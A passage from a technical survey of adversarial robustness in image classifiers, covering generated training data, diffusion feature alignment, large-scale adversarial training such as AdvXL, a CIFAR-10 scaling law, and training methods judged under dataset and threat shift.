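This doesn't contradict the threat-shift gain that Li's group measured. The group trained its networks against l-infinity attacks and found almost no relation on CIFAR-10 between l-infinity robustness and robustness to StAdv. A 4-point gain in the average can therefore come mainly from the larger l-infinity radius, the l2 attack and ReColor, with little from StAdv. The two benchmarks give opposite results for ReColor, but one covers networks with perceptual training at the least favourable strength,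 and the other covers l-infinity training at a single strength.

Extra data doesn't always reduce robustness to the worst attack either. It left the lowest ratio about the same with l-infinity training, lowered it with l2 training, and raised it with training on all three norms together. More images therefore appear to strengthen mainly the kind of robustness that training against the chosen attack already builds, and someone worried about spatial distortions can't rely on extra data for protection.

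### Vision transformers on CIFAR-10

Generated images have made transformers competitive on CIFAR-10, where Singh and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they hardly work. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained a ViT-B that cuts the 32×32 image into 2×2 squares. With the 50 million EDM images and 2,000 epochs, it reached 71.3% robust accuracy. The WideResNet-70-16, which has about three times as many weights, reached 70.7% with the same number of images and epochs.

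The transformer's lead is larger against an attack it wasn't trained on. Under an l2 attack with a radius of 0.5, the transformer has 72.0% robust accuracy and the WideResNet has 69.8%. Singh's ViT-B had a similar strength against l2 attacks on ImageNet.

The ViT needs both the data and long training. In a shorter run of 500 epochs on 20 million images, it scored 66.4%, below the much smaller WideResNet-28-10 after 2,400 epochs.

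### Using the diffusion model's internal features

A diffusion model can't clean up a noisy picture without information about what the picture shows, so its internal features carry that information. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses these features as a second training signal, alongside the generated pictures, in a method called diffusion representation alignment (DRA).

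For each training image, they add a small amount of noise to the clean version and pass it through the frozen diffusion model, taking the features from a middle layer. The classifier receives the attacked version of the same image. A small three-layer network translates the classifier's features into the diffusion model's feature space, and the loss rewards agreement between the two:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{AT}} - \lambda\,\cos\left(p(h_{\mathrm{cls}}(x')),\; h_{\mathrm{diff}}(\tilde{x})\right)$$

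Here L_AT is the usual adversarial training loss, x′ is the attacked image, x̃ is the noisy one, h stands for the features, p is the translating network, and λ is 1.2. Only the classifier remains after training, so the method adds no computation at inference. Training takes 4% longer on CIFAR-10 and 13% longer on ImageNet.

The next table gives CIFAR-10 results without and then with DRA. The l2 attack was not part of the training.

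| Network | Generated images | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | none | 55.3 → 57.7 | 62.3 → 66.1 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 63.4 → 64.1 | 66.7 → 69.2 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 67.3 → 67.9 | 70.3 → 71.8 |
| ViT-B | 20 million | 66.4 → 67.7 | 70.1 → 72.5 |
| ViT-B | 50 million | 71.3 → 72.0 | 72.0 → 73.7 |

The gain under l-infinity is small once there are many generated images. The gain is larger under l2 in every row, so DRA may help more with unfamiliar attacks than the usual test suggests. But an l2 attack is a mild form of threat shift, and the group didn't test spatial or colour attacks.

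The results depend heavily on the source of the features. Huang and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the same noisy images, with the same architecture as the diffusion model's encoder, and used its features as the target. Robust accuracy fell to 62.6%, below the 63.4% reached without alignment. When they used features from three pretrained image encoders (DINOv3, MAE and CLIP) on ImageNet, training collapsed within a few epochs, even after they reduced λ to 0.1. They attribute the advantage of diffusion features to denoising, which teaches the model to keep its features stable when the input changes slightly.

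However, diffusion features alone don't make a classifier robust. An earlier method, which trained only a small classifier on frozen diffusion features, had a reported robust accuracy of 46.0%. It relied on random noise at test time, and an attack that averaged over this noise reduced its robust accuracy to 17.3%.

Generated images and DRA seem to affect a network differently. The group counted how many feature-space directions a CIFAR-10 network needs to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. With plain adversarial training, the network needed 14. Generated images reduced this to 11, while DRA without generated images raised it to 42. This is some evidence that the two methods complement each other, though it comes from one network per setting.

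### Generated images on ImageNet

ImageNet makes every step of the pipeline harder. A generator has to cover 1,000 classes instead of ten, and the images are much larger. Fifty million generated images are a thousand times the CIFAR-10 training set, but the four or five million used in the ImageNet experiments below are only three to four times the number of real photographs.

Gowal and colleagues added five million DDPM images to the training of a ResNet-152, keeping each batch 80% real. After 100 epochs, robust accuracy at 4/255 was 42.3% with the generated images and 40.0% without them. After 200 epochs, the figures were 45.3% and 44.4%, so most of the advantage had gone. A ResNet-50 gained only 0.2 points. The group considers this consistent with its explanation, since a smaller network has less capacity to spare for imperfect images.

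They reported a much larger gain, from 21.6% to 26.7%, on TinyImageNet, which has 200 of the ImageNet classes at 64×64 pixels. But the generator was trained on the full ImageNet, which has more than twice as many photographs per class as TinyImageNet. The generated images could therefore carry information from real photographs missing from the classifier's training set. Clean accuracy rose by 9 points, which also suggests that the classifier had access to new data.

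The 2026 results look better. Huang and colleagues generated four million images with LightningDiT, a newer diffusion model, and fine-tuned a ConvNeXt-B and a ViT-B for 100 epochs. Both networks started from DINOv3 weights, which come from self-supervised training on a web-scale image set. All robust accuracies are measured with AutoAttack, at a radius of 4/255 for l-infinity and 2 for l2.

| Training | ConvNeXt-B, clean | ConvNeXt-B, l-infinity | ConvNeXt-B, l2 | ViT-B, clean | ViT-B, l-infinity | ViT-B, l2 |
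|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 71.9 | 49.4 | 40.0 | 73.8 | 51.6 | 53.3 |
| With DRA | 74.5 | 51.8 | 44.7 | 76.2 | 53.0 | 55.4 |
| With generated images | 74.4 | 54.3 | 43.5 | 74.7 | 54.9 | 50.8 |
| With both | 76.3 | 56.4 | 47.6 | 76.9 | 55.5 | 55.8 |

Generated images raised robust accuracy under l-infinity attacks by 4.9 points for ConvNeXt-B and 3.3 for ViT-B, several times the gains Gowal's group had found. DRA added another 2.1 points for ConvNeXt-B and 0.7 for ViT-B. In a separate test on a randomly initialized ViT-B, DRA raised robust accuracy from 48.1% to 50.2%, so it helps more when the network starts without strong features.

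These gains start from a fairly low baseline. Singh's plain ConvNeXt-B reached 54.3% after 50 epochs with heavy augmentation and no generated images, the same as Huang's ConvNeXt-B with four million generated images. With a convolutional stem and 250 epochs, Singh's version reached 56.1%, about the same as Huang's best result. Generated images compare slightly better on ViT-B, where Huang's model reached 55.5% and Singh's version with the stem reached 54.7%. The recipes differ in too many ways to say why, but generated images and a good augmentation recipe may provide some of the same benefit. Similarly, Rebuffi's group found that CutMix helped much less on CIFAR-10 once they added extra images.

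Wu and Huang's 71.54%, the highest ImageNet figure mentioned so far, also comes from training with synthetic data. They scaled up the training at the same time, so we can't tell from this figure how much the synthetic images contributed.

On ImageNet, using extra real images only for pretraining has helped little. Liu's and Singh's groups both found that starting from ImageNet-21K weights hardly changed the final robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 experiments instead used the extra images in the adversarial training itself, which may explain their larger gains.

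The effect of generated images on robustness under shift is almost unknown for ImageNet. The extra-data comparison by Li and colleagues covers only CIFAR-10, and neither Gowal's nor Huang's group attacked shifted photographs. Under threat shift, generated images raised ConvNeXt-B's l2 robustness by 3.5 points but lowered ViT-B's by 2.5. ViT-B's loss disappeared only when the generated images were combined with DRA.

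The fitted ImageNet line roughly predicts that the 4.9 points ConvNeXt-B gained from generated images would translate to a gain of about 2.4 points under dataset shift. A generator trained only on ImageNet photographs produces more pictures of the same kind, and few of them are likely to resemble the drawings in ImageNet-R or the odd viewpoints in ObjectNet, so there is little reason to expect a larger gain.

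## Larger models and adversarial training on web-scale data

Large networks gained more from generated images than small ones, so researchers seeking more robustness have usually increased model size and training data together. Doing so has raised the best robust accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from about 60% to more than 71%. There are far fewer results for images under distribution shift, and those come from much smaller models.

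### Three architectures at three sizes

Li and colleagues compared three sizes each of Liu's ResNets, Singh's ConvNeXts with a convolutional stem, and the WideResNets that Rebuffi's group trained on CIFAR-10.

| Model | Weights (millions) | Robust, ID | Robust, dataset shift | Effective, dataset shift | Robust, threat shift | Effective, threat shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 32.0 | 9.2 | −0.53 | 13.7 | −0.52 |
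| ResNet-101 | 45 | 39.8 | 12.4 | −1.08 | 16.8 | −1.72 |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 43.6 | 14.1 | −1.26 | 17.2 | −3.47 |
| ConvNeXt-S, CS | 50 | 52.7 | 19.4 | −0.42 | 26.9 | +1.14 |
| ConvNeXt-B, CS | 89 | 56.2 | 21.8 | +0.26 | 27.9 | +0.16 |
| ConvNeXt-L, CS | 198 | 57.8 | 23.1 | +0.80 | 28.0 | −0.63 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | 60.9 | 38.5 | +0.35 | 33.6 | +0.36 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 64.3 | 41.0 | +0.35 | 34.1 | −0.76 |
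| WideResNet-106-16 | 415 | 64.8 | 41.4 | +0.42 | 33.9 | −1.22 |

The larger ResNets are more robust under dataset shift but have lower effective robustness. This is possible because the fitted line's prediction, which effective robustness subtracts, rises with ID robustness. From ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, ID robustness rises by 11.6 points, so the line predicts a gain of 5.6 points under dataset shift. The actual gain is 4.9:

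$$\underbrace{(14.13-9.23)}_{4.9}-\underbrace{0.486\times(43.62-32.02)}_{5.6}\approx-0.7$$

ResNet-152 is still the better choice for changed images. It just keeps less of its robustness than most models with the same ID score.

From S to L, ConvNeXt's robustness under dataset shift rises by 3.7 points, more than the 2.5 the line predicts. Under threat shift it rises by only 1.1 points, less than the predicted 2.9, so effective robustness falls by 1.8 points. The WideResNets gain almost nothing under threat shift, even with eleven times as many weights.

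Li and colleagues average the three series and conclude that scaling up improves effective robustness under dataset shift but "dramatically impairs" it under threat shift. The average improvement is only about 0.2 points, and ConvNeXt improves while ResNet gets worse. The drop under threat shift looks more reliable because it is about 2.1 points and appears in all three series.

However, Singh's ConvNeXts differ in more than size. Wang lists 100 epochs of adversarial training for the large model and 250 for the base model. The small model's score matches Singh's 50-epoch version. Liu's ConvNeXt and Swin models are a better test of size because all sizes were trained with the same recipe. The effective values below for the small and large models are reconstructed from the fitted lines.

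| Model | Robust, ID | Robust, dataset shift | Effective, dataset shift | Robust, threat shift | Effective, threat shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S | 51.7 | 19.4 | +0.1 | 25.0 | −0.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 56.0 | 21.7 | +0.3 | 27.0 | −0.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 58.8 | 23.4 | +0.6 | 30.1 | +1.0 |
| Swin-S | 52.1 | 19.7 | +0.2 | 24.7 | −0.7 |
| Swin-B | 56.3 | 21.5 | −0.1 | 27.0 | −0.7 |
| Swin-L | 59.8 | 23.6 | +0.3 | 29.9 | +0.2 |

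In these two series, the largest model has the highest effective robustness under threat shift, and its raw score is about 5 points above the small model's. Scaling up therefore doesn't always reduce robustness to unfamiliar attacks relative to the line. Under dataset shift, larger models gain roughly as much robustness as the line predicts.

### How AdvXL makes large-scale training affordable

Wang's group used a method called AdvXL to train its billion-parameter model on more than a billion images. (This is a different group from the Wang and Pang who trained CIFAR-10 networks on EDM images.) AdvXL divides training into two stages because the group estimated that training at full resolution with a strong attack throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute.

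The long first stage uses 112×112-pixel images and a weak, single-step attack. At this size, a ViT with 16×16 patches processes 49 tokens per image, compared with 196 at 224×224. The short second stage returns to 224×224 pixels and uses a three-step attack. In the basic ImageNet run, the network processes 256 million images in the first stage and 38 million in the second, counting repeats.

Wang's group tested these choices on a ViT-B, measuring robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 4/255. Shrinking the images cut compute by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%. Hiding three quarters of the patches cut compute by the same amount but gave only 46.5%, or 49.3% when the visible patches formed one block. Using one, two or three attack steps in the first stage barely changed the result, which stayed between 52.5% and 52.6%. The number of steps mattered more in the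 second stage, where one step gave 50.6% and three gave 52.5%. Without a second stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3%.

Web images come with captions instead of class labels. AdvXL passes each caption through a text encoder from a CLIP-style model, which turns it into a list of numbers and stays frozen during training. The image encoder learns to produce a similar list for the matching picture. For image i in a batch, half of the loss is

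$$-\log\frac{\exp(h^{I}_i\cdot h^{T}_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(h^{I}_i\cdot h^{T}_j/\tau)}$$

where h^I stands for the image lists, h^T for the caption lists, and τ is a learned scale. This is small when the image matches its own caption much better than the other captions in the batch. The other half compares each caption with all the images in the same way. The attacker changes the pixels to raise this loss, so adversarial training works without class labels.

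### Separating model size, data and training length

The next table gives the main AdvXL experiments, with robust accuracy again measured under 20 steps of PGD. ViT-L and ViT-H are larger versions of ViT-B. LAION-400M and DataComp-1B contain about 400 million and 1.3 billion captioned images from the web.

| Model | Data added to ImageNet | Images processed in first stage | Compute (first row = 1) | Clean | Robust |
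|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 256 million | 1 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L | none | 256 million | 3 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H | none | 256 million | 11 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 3 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 7 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 16 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 18 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
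| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 77 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

On standard ImageNet, moving from ViT-B to ViT-L adds 2.2 points, but moving from ViT-L to ViT-H adds only 0.2. With ImageNet-21K, the move to ViT-H adds 2.2 points, so the largest model seems to need more data to benefit from its size. The ViT-H runs also used a two-step attack in the first stage and, with the larger datasets, even smaller images, so these comparisons don't fully isolate the effects of model size and data.

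Two of the ViT-L comparisons separate the effect of extra data from that of longer training. Adding ImageNet-21K without increasing the total number of images processed raises robust accuracy by 1.4 points. The network then trains on each image about 20 times instead of 200, so the gain comes from the greater variety of images. Tripling the length of the first stage adds another 2.2 points. Longer training on standard ImageNet alone gave diminishing gains in the group's early experiments, which suggests that extra training helps most when there are new images to learn from.

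The web-scale results can't be separated into individual effects this way. The switch to LAION-400M enlarged the dataset, tripled the number of images processed, and replaced labels with captions, all at once. The DataComp run also changed the model. Training a ViT-H on 5.12 billion images from ImageNet-21K, counting repeats, would show how much of the jump to 68.2% came from new data, but the published experiments don't include this run.

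ViT also overtook ConvNeXt at larger scale. On standard ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B reached 54.2% and ViT-B 52.5%, but with LAION-400M, ViT-L reached 62.2% and ConvNeXt-L 58.5%. ViT-L has about 50% more weights than ConvNeXt-L, so size may explain part of its lead. Including Swin would have required changes to its design, because the shrunken images made the feature map in its last stage smaller than its attention window.

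### Unfamiliar norms and image resolution

The final AdvXL models had a short extra training stage at 336×336 pixels. The table compares them with earlier models under AutoAttack, at the usual radii of 4/255 for l-infinity, 2 for l2 and 75 for l1. Both AdvXL models were trained only against l-infinity attacks.

| Model | Image size | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's ConvNeXt-L, CS | 224 | 77.0 | 57.7 | 47.0 | 22.2 |
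| Singh's ConvNeXt-L, CS | 320 | 78.2 | 59.4 | 56.2 | 33.8 |
| AdvXL ViT-H | 336 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 46.0 |
| AdvXL ViT-g (1 billion weights) | 336 | 83.9 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 46.7 |

Under l-infinity, ViT-g beats the previous best, Liu's Swin-L (59.6%), by 11.4 points, with about 12 times as much training compute. It beats the best earlier l2 and l1 results by 14.2 and 12.9 points. ViT-H and ViT-g are the only web-scale models compared with the same data and number of images. ViT-g scores 1.2 points higher than ViT-H under l-infinity and less than a point higher under l2 and l1, and uses 60% more compute.

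In the two ConvNeXt-L rows, testing the same network on larger images raises l2 robustness by 9.2 points and l1 robustness by 11.6. The l2 and l1 radii stay at 2 and 75, but a larger image spreads the same total change over more pixels. At 336×336, an l2 radius of 2 is only about as strong as a radius of 1.3 at 224×224, and an l1 radius of 75 is about as strong as 33. AdvXL's lead is therefore best judged against the ConvNeXt-L at 320×320, because it would look about 10 points larger against the same network at 224×224.

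At this scale, robustness to attacks in norms not used in training has grown at least as much as robustness to the training attack. Wang's group did not test spatial or perceptual attacks, and l-infinity robustness is a much weaker predictor of robustness to those.

Wang's group tested AdvXL only on ordinary ImageNet validation images, not under dataset shift. The fitted line predicts about 29% for ViT-g under dataset shift. The group has released the trained weights, so others could check this prediction.

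Wu and Huang report 71.54% on ImageNet, the highest score mentioned so far, but it is only half a point above AdvXL's, a gap about the size of the sampling error on 5,000 images. They scaled up generated data instead of web photographs. The training loss sometimes oscillated and led to overfitting, and they developed ways to reduce this. Earlier attempts with generated images on ImageNet had gained only a few points, but this result suggests that a billion captioned photographs may not be necessary.

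Scale also helps somewhat in tests that don't use gradient-based attacks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Robustness grew with the logarithm of both data and model size, so each tenfold increase added a similar amount. An attacker with access to the network can search for much more harmful image changes than those tests used.

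### A scaling law for robust CIFAR-10 networks

AdvXL includes only a handful of runs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran a far more systematic experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings with FIDs from 1.65 (the most realistic) to 35.5. With rare exceptions, they trained each network on each image only once.

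They fitted several formulas to the results. The main one, slightly rearranged, is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\varepsilon}$$

L is the TRADES loss on test images, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The other letters are fitted constants (ε is not the attack radius here). A larger network shrinks the term with N, and more images shrink the term with D. The last term is a floor that neither can lower. Less realistic images raise this floor and increase the number of images needed to approach it.

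The formula predicted the losses well for two generator settings left out of the fit. It failed for the least realistic images, but a more complex formula that covered them led to similar conclusions.

The fitted lower limit on the loss is 0.56 for one of the best generators, which has an FID of 1.76, and 0.48 for hypothetical perfect images. With that generator and 10²⁵ arithmetic operations of training, thousands of times more than any network in the study used, the predicted loss is 0.61. At that scale, perfect images would lower the loss by 0.08, more than the 0.05 possible with unlimited further compute.

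The formula also gives the best way to divide compute between a larger network and more images. For realistic images, the number of weights should grow roughly as the 0.48 power of compute and the number of images as the 0.52 power. A hundredfold increase in compute should therefore go to about nine times as many weights and eleven times as many images. By this standard, Wang and Pang's WideResNet-70-16 was too large for its data. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a smaller network, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more images and raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%. Their best network, a WideResNet-94-16, reached 73.7% after processing 500 million images.

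Converted into accuracies, the predicted losses show robust accuracy levelling off near 90%. Matching the paper's estimate of human performance, also about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 processors. That compute estimate extrapolates the curve to more than a billion times the compute of the runs used to fit it, so a small error in the exponents would change it greatly. The formula also describes only WideResNets trained with one method. It is good evidence that enlarging the current recipe brings slow progress, but weaker evidence for a plateau at exactly 90%.

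### Attacks that change what people see

A plateau below 100% would make sense if some attacks changed what the picture shows. To check this, three members of Bartoldson's team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that the best network got wrong under AutoAttack. The three people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, roughly 25 percentage points less than on the same images before the attack.

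An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters classified it correctly, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters and the network chose the same wrong class, as when a horse now looked like another animal. The rest showed nothing clear. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

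If people would have classified all the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. This agreement may be partly a coincidence. The raters were few and knew the purpose of the study. The attacks also targeted the network, so the figure does not measure how well people would withstand attacks aimed at them. Attacks on a more robust network would produce different images. Earlier work that the group cites found that images made to fool robust networks also fool people more easily, so human accuracy could fall as networks improve.

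These results are for 32×32 images and a radius of 8/255. On large photographs at 4/255, a much smaller share of attacks may change the class an image appears to show, but the group leaves that question open. For CIFAR-10, the results make 100% robustness an unrealistic endpoint. Extending the fitted line to 90% ID robustness instead of 100% lowers the predicted robustness under dataset shift from 66% to 59%.

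### Scores at the top of the leaderboard

RobustBench ranks Bartoldson's 73.7% network first on CIFAR-10. The runner-up, MeanSparse, is the same network with an added operation that removes small variations in its internal features. It scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the added operation reduced that to 73.1%, below the unmodified network. A gain of one or two points at this level can therefore come from a design that is harder for AutoAttack to attack but no more robust.

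In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate another possible problem, that huge generated training sets inflate benchmark scores by resembling the test images too closely in the features a network uses. Testing on changed images offers a partial check. Wang and Pang's largest CIFAR-10 network lost much of its lead over the DDPM-trained network under dataset shift, which is consistent with this explanation but also with others.

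### Exponential misalignment

Even the most robust networks give confident answers to images that look like noise to people. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how varied these images are. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as cat, as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% probability. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the class probability passed 90%.

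To estimate how many dimensions the sampled images occupy, they used the participation ratio,

$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where each λ is the variance of the images along one independent direction. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, d is 10.

Real CIFAR-10 images of one class have a participation ratio, a measure of dimension, of about 10. The images that a normally trained WideResNet assigns to one class have a ratio of about 3,060, nearly the maximum of 3,072 for images of that size. Because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, the network classifies vastly more images as cats than a person would. This is the "exponential misalignment" in the paper's title. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose. It ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000 across classes for a network with 43%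 robust accuracy, and averaged about 250 for the most robust networks.

On ImageNet, the ratio was about 20 for real photographs and more than 130,000 for a normally trained ResNet-50, out of 150,528 possible dimensions. Robust models again had lower ratios, and the most robust tended to have the lowest.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that these large sets cause adversarial examples. If the images a network accepts as cats fill almost all of image space, every picture of a dog lies close to one of them. In a simplified model with ellipsoids at random positions, the expected squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension rises to the maximum. In the networks, the search also moved further from the starting noise when the set had fewer dimensions.

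This evidence is partly circular. The search starts from noise, which varies in every direction. If a tiny change is enough to make a network confident, the search ends close to where it started, and the sampled images are almost as varied as the noise. The participation ratio may therefore partly measure how easily an attacker can change the network's prediction, which robust accuracy already measures. The fixed 90% threshold adds to the problem. Robust networks typically assign only 60% to 70% probability to test images they classify correctly, so the images sampled for them are unusually clear-cut.

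The results suggest that today's largest robust networks have moved closer to the variety of real pictures but are still far from it. The 18 networks differ in architecture, data and training method, so the study can't show how much of the reduction comes from size, or whether more scale would close the gap. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the sampled images for dog, deer and horse had participation ratios of 80 to 140, and some were recognisable as those animals. Most samples from classes with higher ratios still looked like noise.

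## Training methods that hold up against unfamiliar attacks

Augmentation, extra data and larger models mostly move a network along the fitted line. Li and colleagues found four training methods whose CIFAR-10 networks lie 6.6 to 16.2 points above the line under threat shift. None of the four does nearly as well under dataset shift. Some of the large gains may come from attacks that work badly on these defences.

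### Variation regularisation

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, looked for a way to prepare a network for a stronger attack than the one available in training. Their method, variation regularisation (VR), adds a penalty to adversarial training:

$$\min_f\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)} L(f(x'),y_i)\;+\;\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\right]$$

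S(x) is the set of altered images that the training attack permits, and h(x) is a list of features, which in most of the experiments are the network's raw class scores. The first term is the ordinary adversarial training loss. The second term uses PGD to search for the two permitted images whose features are furthest apart, and the weight update then moves those features closer together.

The penalty comes from a theorem that limits how much the loss can rise when the real attacker can reach a set of images, T(x), larger than S(x). The rise from S to T is at most a constant times the average feature distance across T. A trainer who doesn't know T can only measure the distance across S, so the theorem supports the penalty only if the distance across T is small whenever the distance across S is small. Dai and colleagues proved that this condition holds for linear feature extractors and the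 l-p norms. For ResNet-18 they could only test it by experiment, and it held between l-infinity and l2 attacks in hundreds of saved networks.

A bound on the loss is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. If a network divides all its scores by 100, the feature distances shrink a hundredfold and the loss hardly changes under attack, but every answer stays the same. The evidence for VR must therefore come from robust accuracy. The table gives results without and then with VR. The training attack was l-infinity at 8/255, and StAdv moves pixels by tiny distances.

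| Network | Clean | l-infinity, 8/255 | l-infinity, 12/255 | StAdv | All attacks at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 85.9 → 72.7 | 49.9 → 49.9 | 28.7 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 25.3 | 1.1 → 14.7 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.8 → 72.9 | 47.5 → 48.8 | 28.1 → 33.7 | 4.4 → 18.6 | 2.5 → 12.6 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNette | 80.6 → 78.0 | 49.6 → 50.8 | 32.4 → 35.6 | 34.3 → 42.4 | 25.7 → 31.8 |

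"All attacks at once" also includes an l2 attack and ReColor, and an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. VR hardly changes robustness to the training attack but clearly improves it at the larger radius, which Dai and colleagues tested with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, VR also lowers the two networks' clean accuracy by 10 to 13 points.

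### Hypersphere embedding

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, changed only the last layer of the network and the loss. The last layer normally compares the image's feature vector z with a weight vector W for each class. The score for class l is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Hypersphere embedding (HE) divides both vectors by their lengths, so only the cosine is left:

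$$\cos\theta_l=\frac{W_l\cdot z}{\|W_l\|\,\|z\|}, \qquad L=-\log\frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y-m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y-m)}+\sum_{l\ne y}e^{s\cos\theta_l}}$$

The margin m makes training harder, because the true class's cosine has to exceed the others by more than m before the loss gets small. The scale s multiplies the cosines, which otherwise lie between −1 and 1. On CIFAR-10, m was 0.2 and s was 15. Both appear only in the training loss, so at test time the network outputs the plain cosines.

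Pang and colleagues give two main reasons why this should suit adversarial training. First, the length of z cannot change which class wins (in a layer without bias terms), so any part of an attack step that changes the length is wasted. With fixed lengths, the training attack finds harder examples in fewer steps. Second, a network can otherwise lower its loss on easy images just by making z longer. Fixing the lengths prevents this, so easy images soon stop contributing and hard ones get more weight.

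### Max-margin training

Ordinary adversarial training uses the same radius for every image, although some images lie much closer to a decision boundary than others. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, replaced the fixed radius with each image's own margin, the length of the smallest change that makes the network answer wrongly:

$$d_\theta(x,y)=\min\|\delta\|\quad\text{such that the network misclassifies } x+\delta$$

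Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) then minimises

$$\sum_{\text{correct}}\max\{0,\;d_{\max}-d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\}\;+\;\beta\sum_{\text{wrong}}L(x_j,y_j)$$

The first sum increases the margins of correctly classified images up to a maximum of d_max, and the second trains the network on images that it misclassifies even without an attack.

The margin is hard to differentiate directly, because the smallest successful change depends on the weights. Ding and colleagues proved that a suitable update that lowers the loss on the image with that change applied also increases the margin. The trainer runs PGD once, then searches along the direction it found, further out if the attack failed and closer in if it succeeded, until the network's answer is about to change. The network trains on the image at that point. If the margin already exceeds d_max, the trainer leaves the image out of the update.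 They report higher robust accuracy, averaged over many radii, than with fixed-radius training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and much less sensitivity to the chosen settings.

### Adaptive smoothing

Adaptive smoothing (AS) combines two finished networks. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, mix the class probabilities g(x) of an accurate but non-robust network with the probabilities h(x) of a robust one. (This is not the group that compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S.) The output for each class is

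$$\log\big((1-\alpha(x))\,g(x)+\alpha(x)\,h(x)\big)$$

The accurate network is easy to fool, but the most an attacker can do is make it give probability 1 to a wrong class. For a fixed α, the mixture still answers correctly if the robust network gives the true class a probability more than (1−α)/α higher than that of any other class. This margin is 0.25 when α is 0.8. On clean images, a confident and correct accurate network can outweigh a robust one that is wrong by less than this margin. The method therefore works when robust networks are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, which Bai and colleagues identify as the key to the improvement.

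A third network, adapted from a detector of attacked images, sets α separately for each image and gives the robust network more weight when it detects an attack. On CIFAR-100, the system reached 85.2% clean accuracy and 38.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. At the time, it ranked second for robustness on RobustBench, and its clean accuracy was ten points higher than that of any other model listed.

### New attacks and new images

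Li and colleagues compared each method with a network trained with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10. The threat-shift score for these models covers l-infinity attacks with a radius of 12/255, l2 attacks with a radius of 0.5, and the same four other attacks as on ImageNet.

| Training | Clean, ID | Robust, ID | Robust, dataset shift | Effective, dataset shift | Robust, threat shift | Effective, threat shift |
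|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.5 | 52.4 | 31.6 | −0.6 | 26.5 | −2.8 |
| VR | 72.7 | 49.9 | 31.8 | +1.5 | 34.7 | +6.6 |
| PGD | 85.3 | 53.5 | 32.1 | −0.9 | 27.9 | −1.9 |
| HE | 85.1 | 53.8 | 32.5 | −0.7 | 46.2 | +16.2 |
| PGD | 80.4 | 39.0 | 22.2 | −0.4 | 21.8 | −1.3 |
| MMA | 84.4 | 41.9 | 24.7 | 0.0 | 35.1 | +10.7 |
| PGD | 91.1 | 66.0 | 42.6 | +0.7 | 34.0 | −1.7 |
| AS | 95.2 | 69.5 | 43.3 | −1.0 | 46.7 | +9.4 |

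HE offers the clearest comparison with PGD training because both networks are WideResNet-34-20s with nearly the same clean and robust accuracies on ordinary images. Under threat shift, however, the HE network scores 46.2% and the PGD-trained network 27.9%. This result lifts the HE network from 70th place on the ordinary test to third in the benchmark's overall ranking for shifted conditions.

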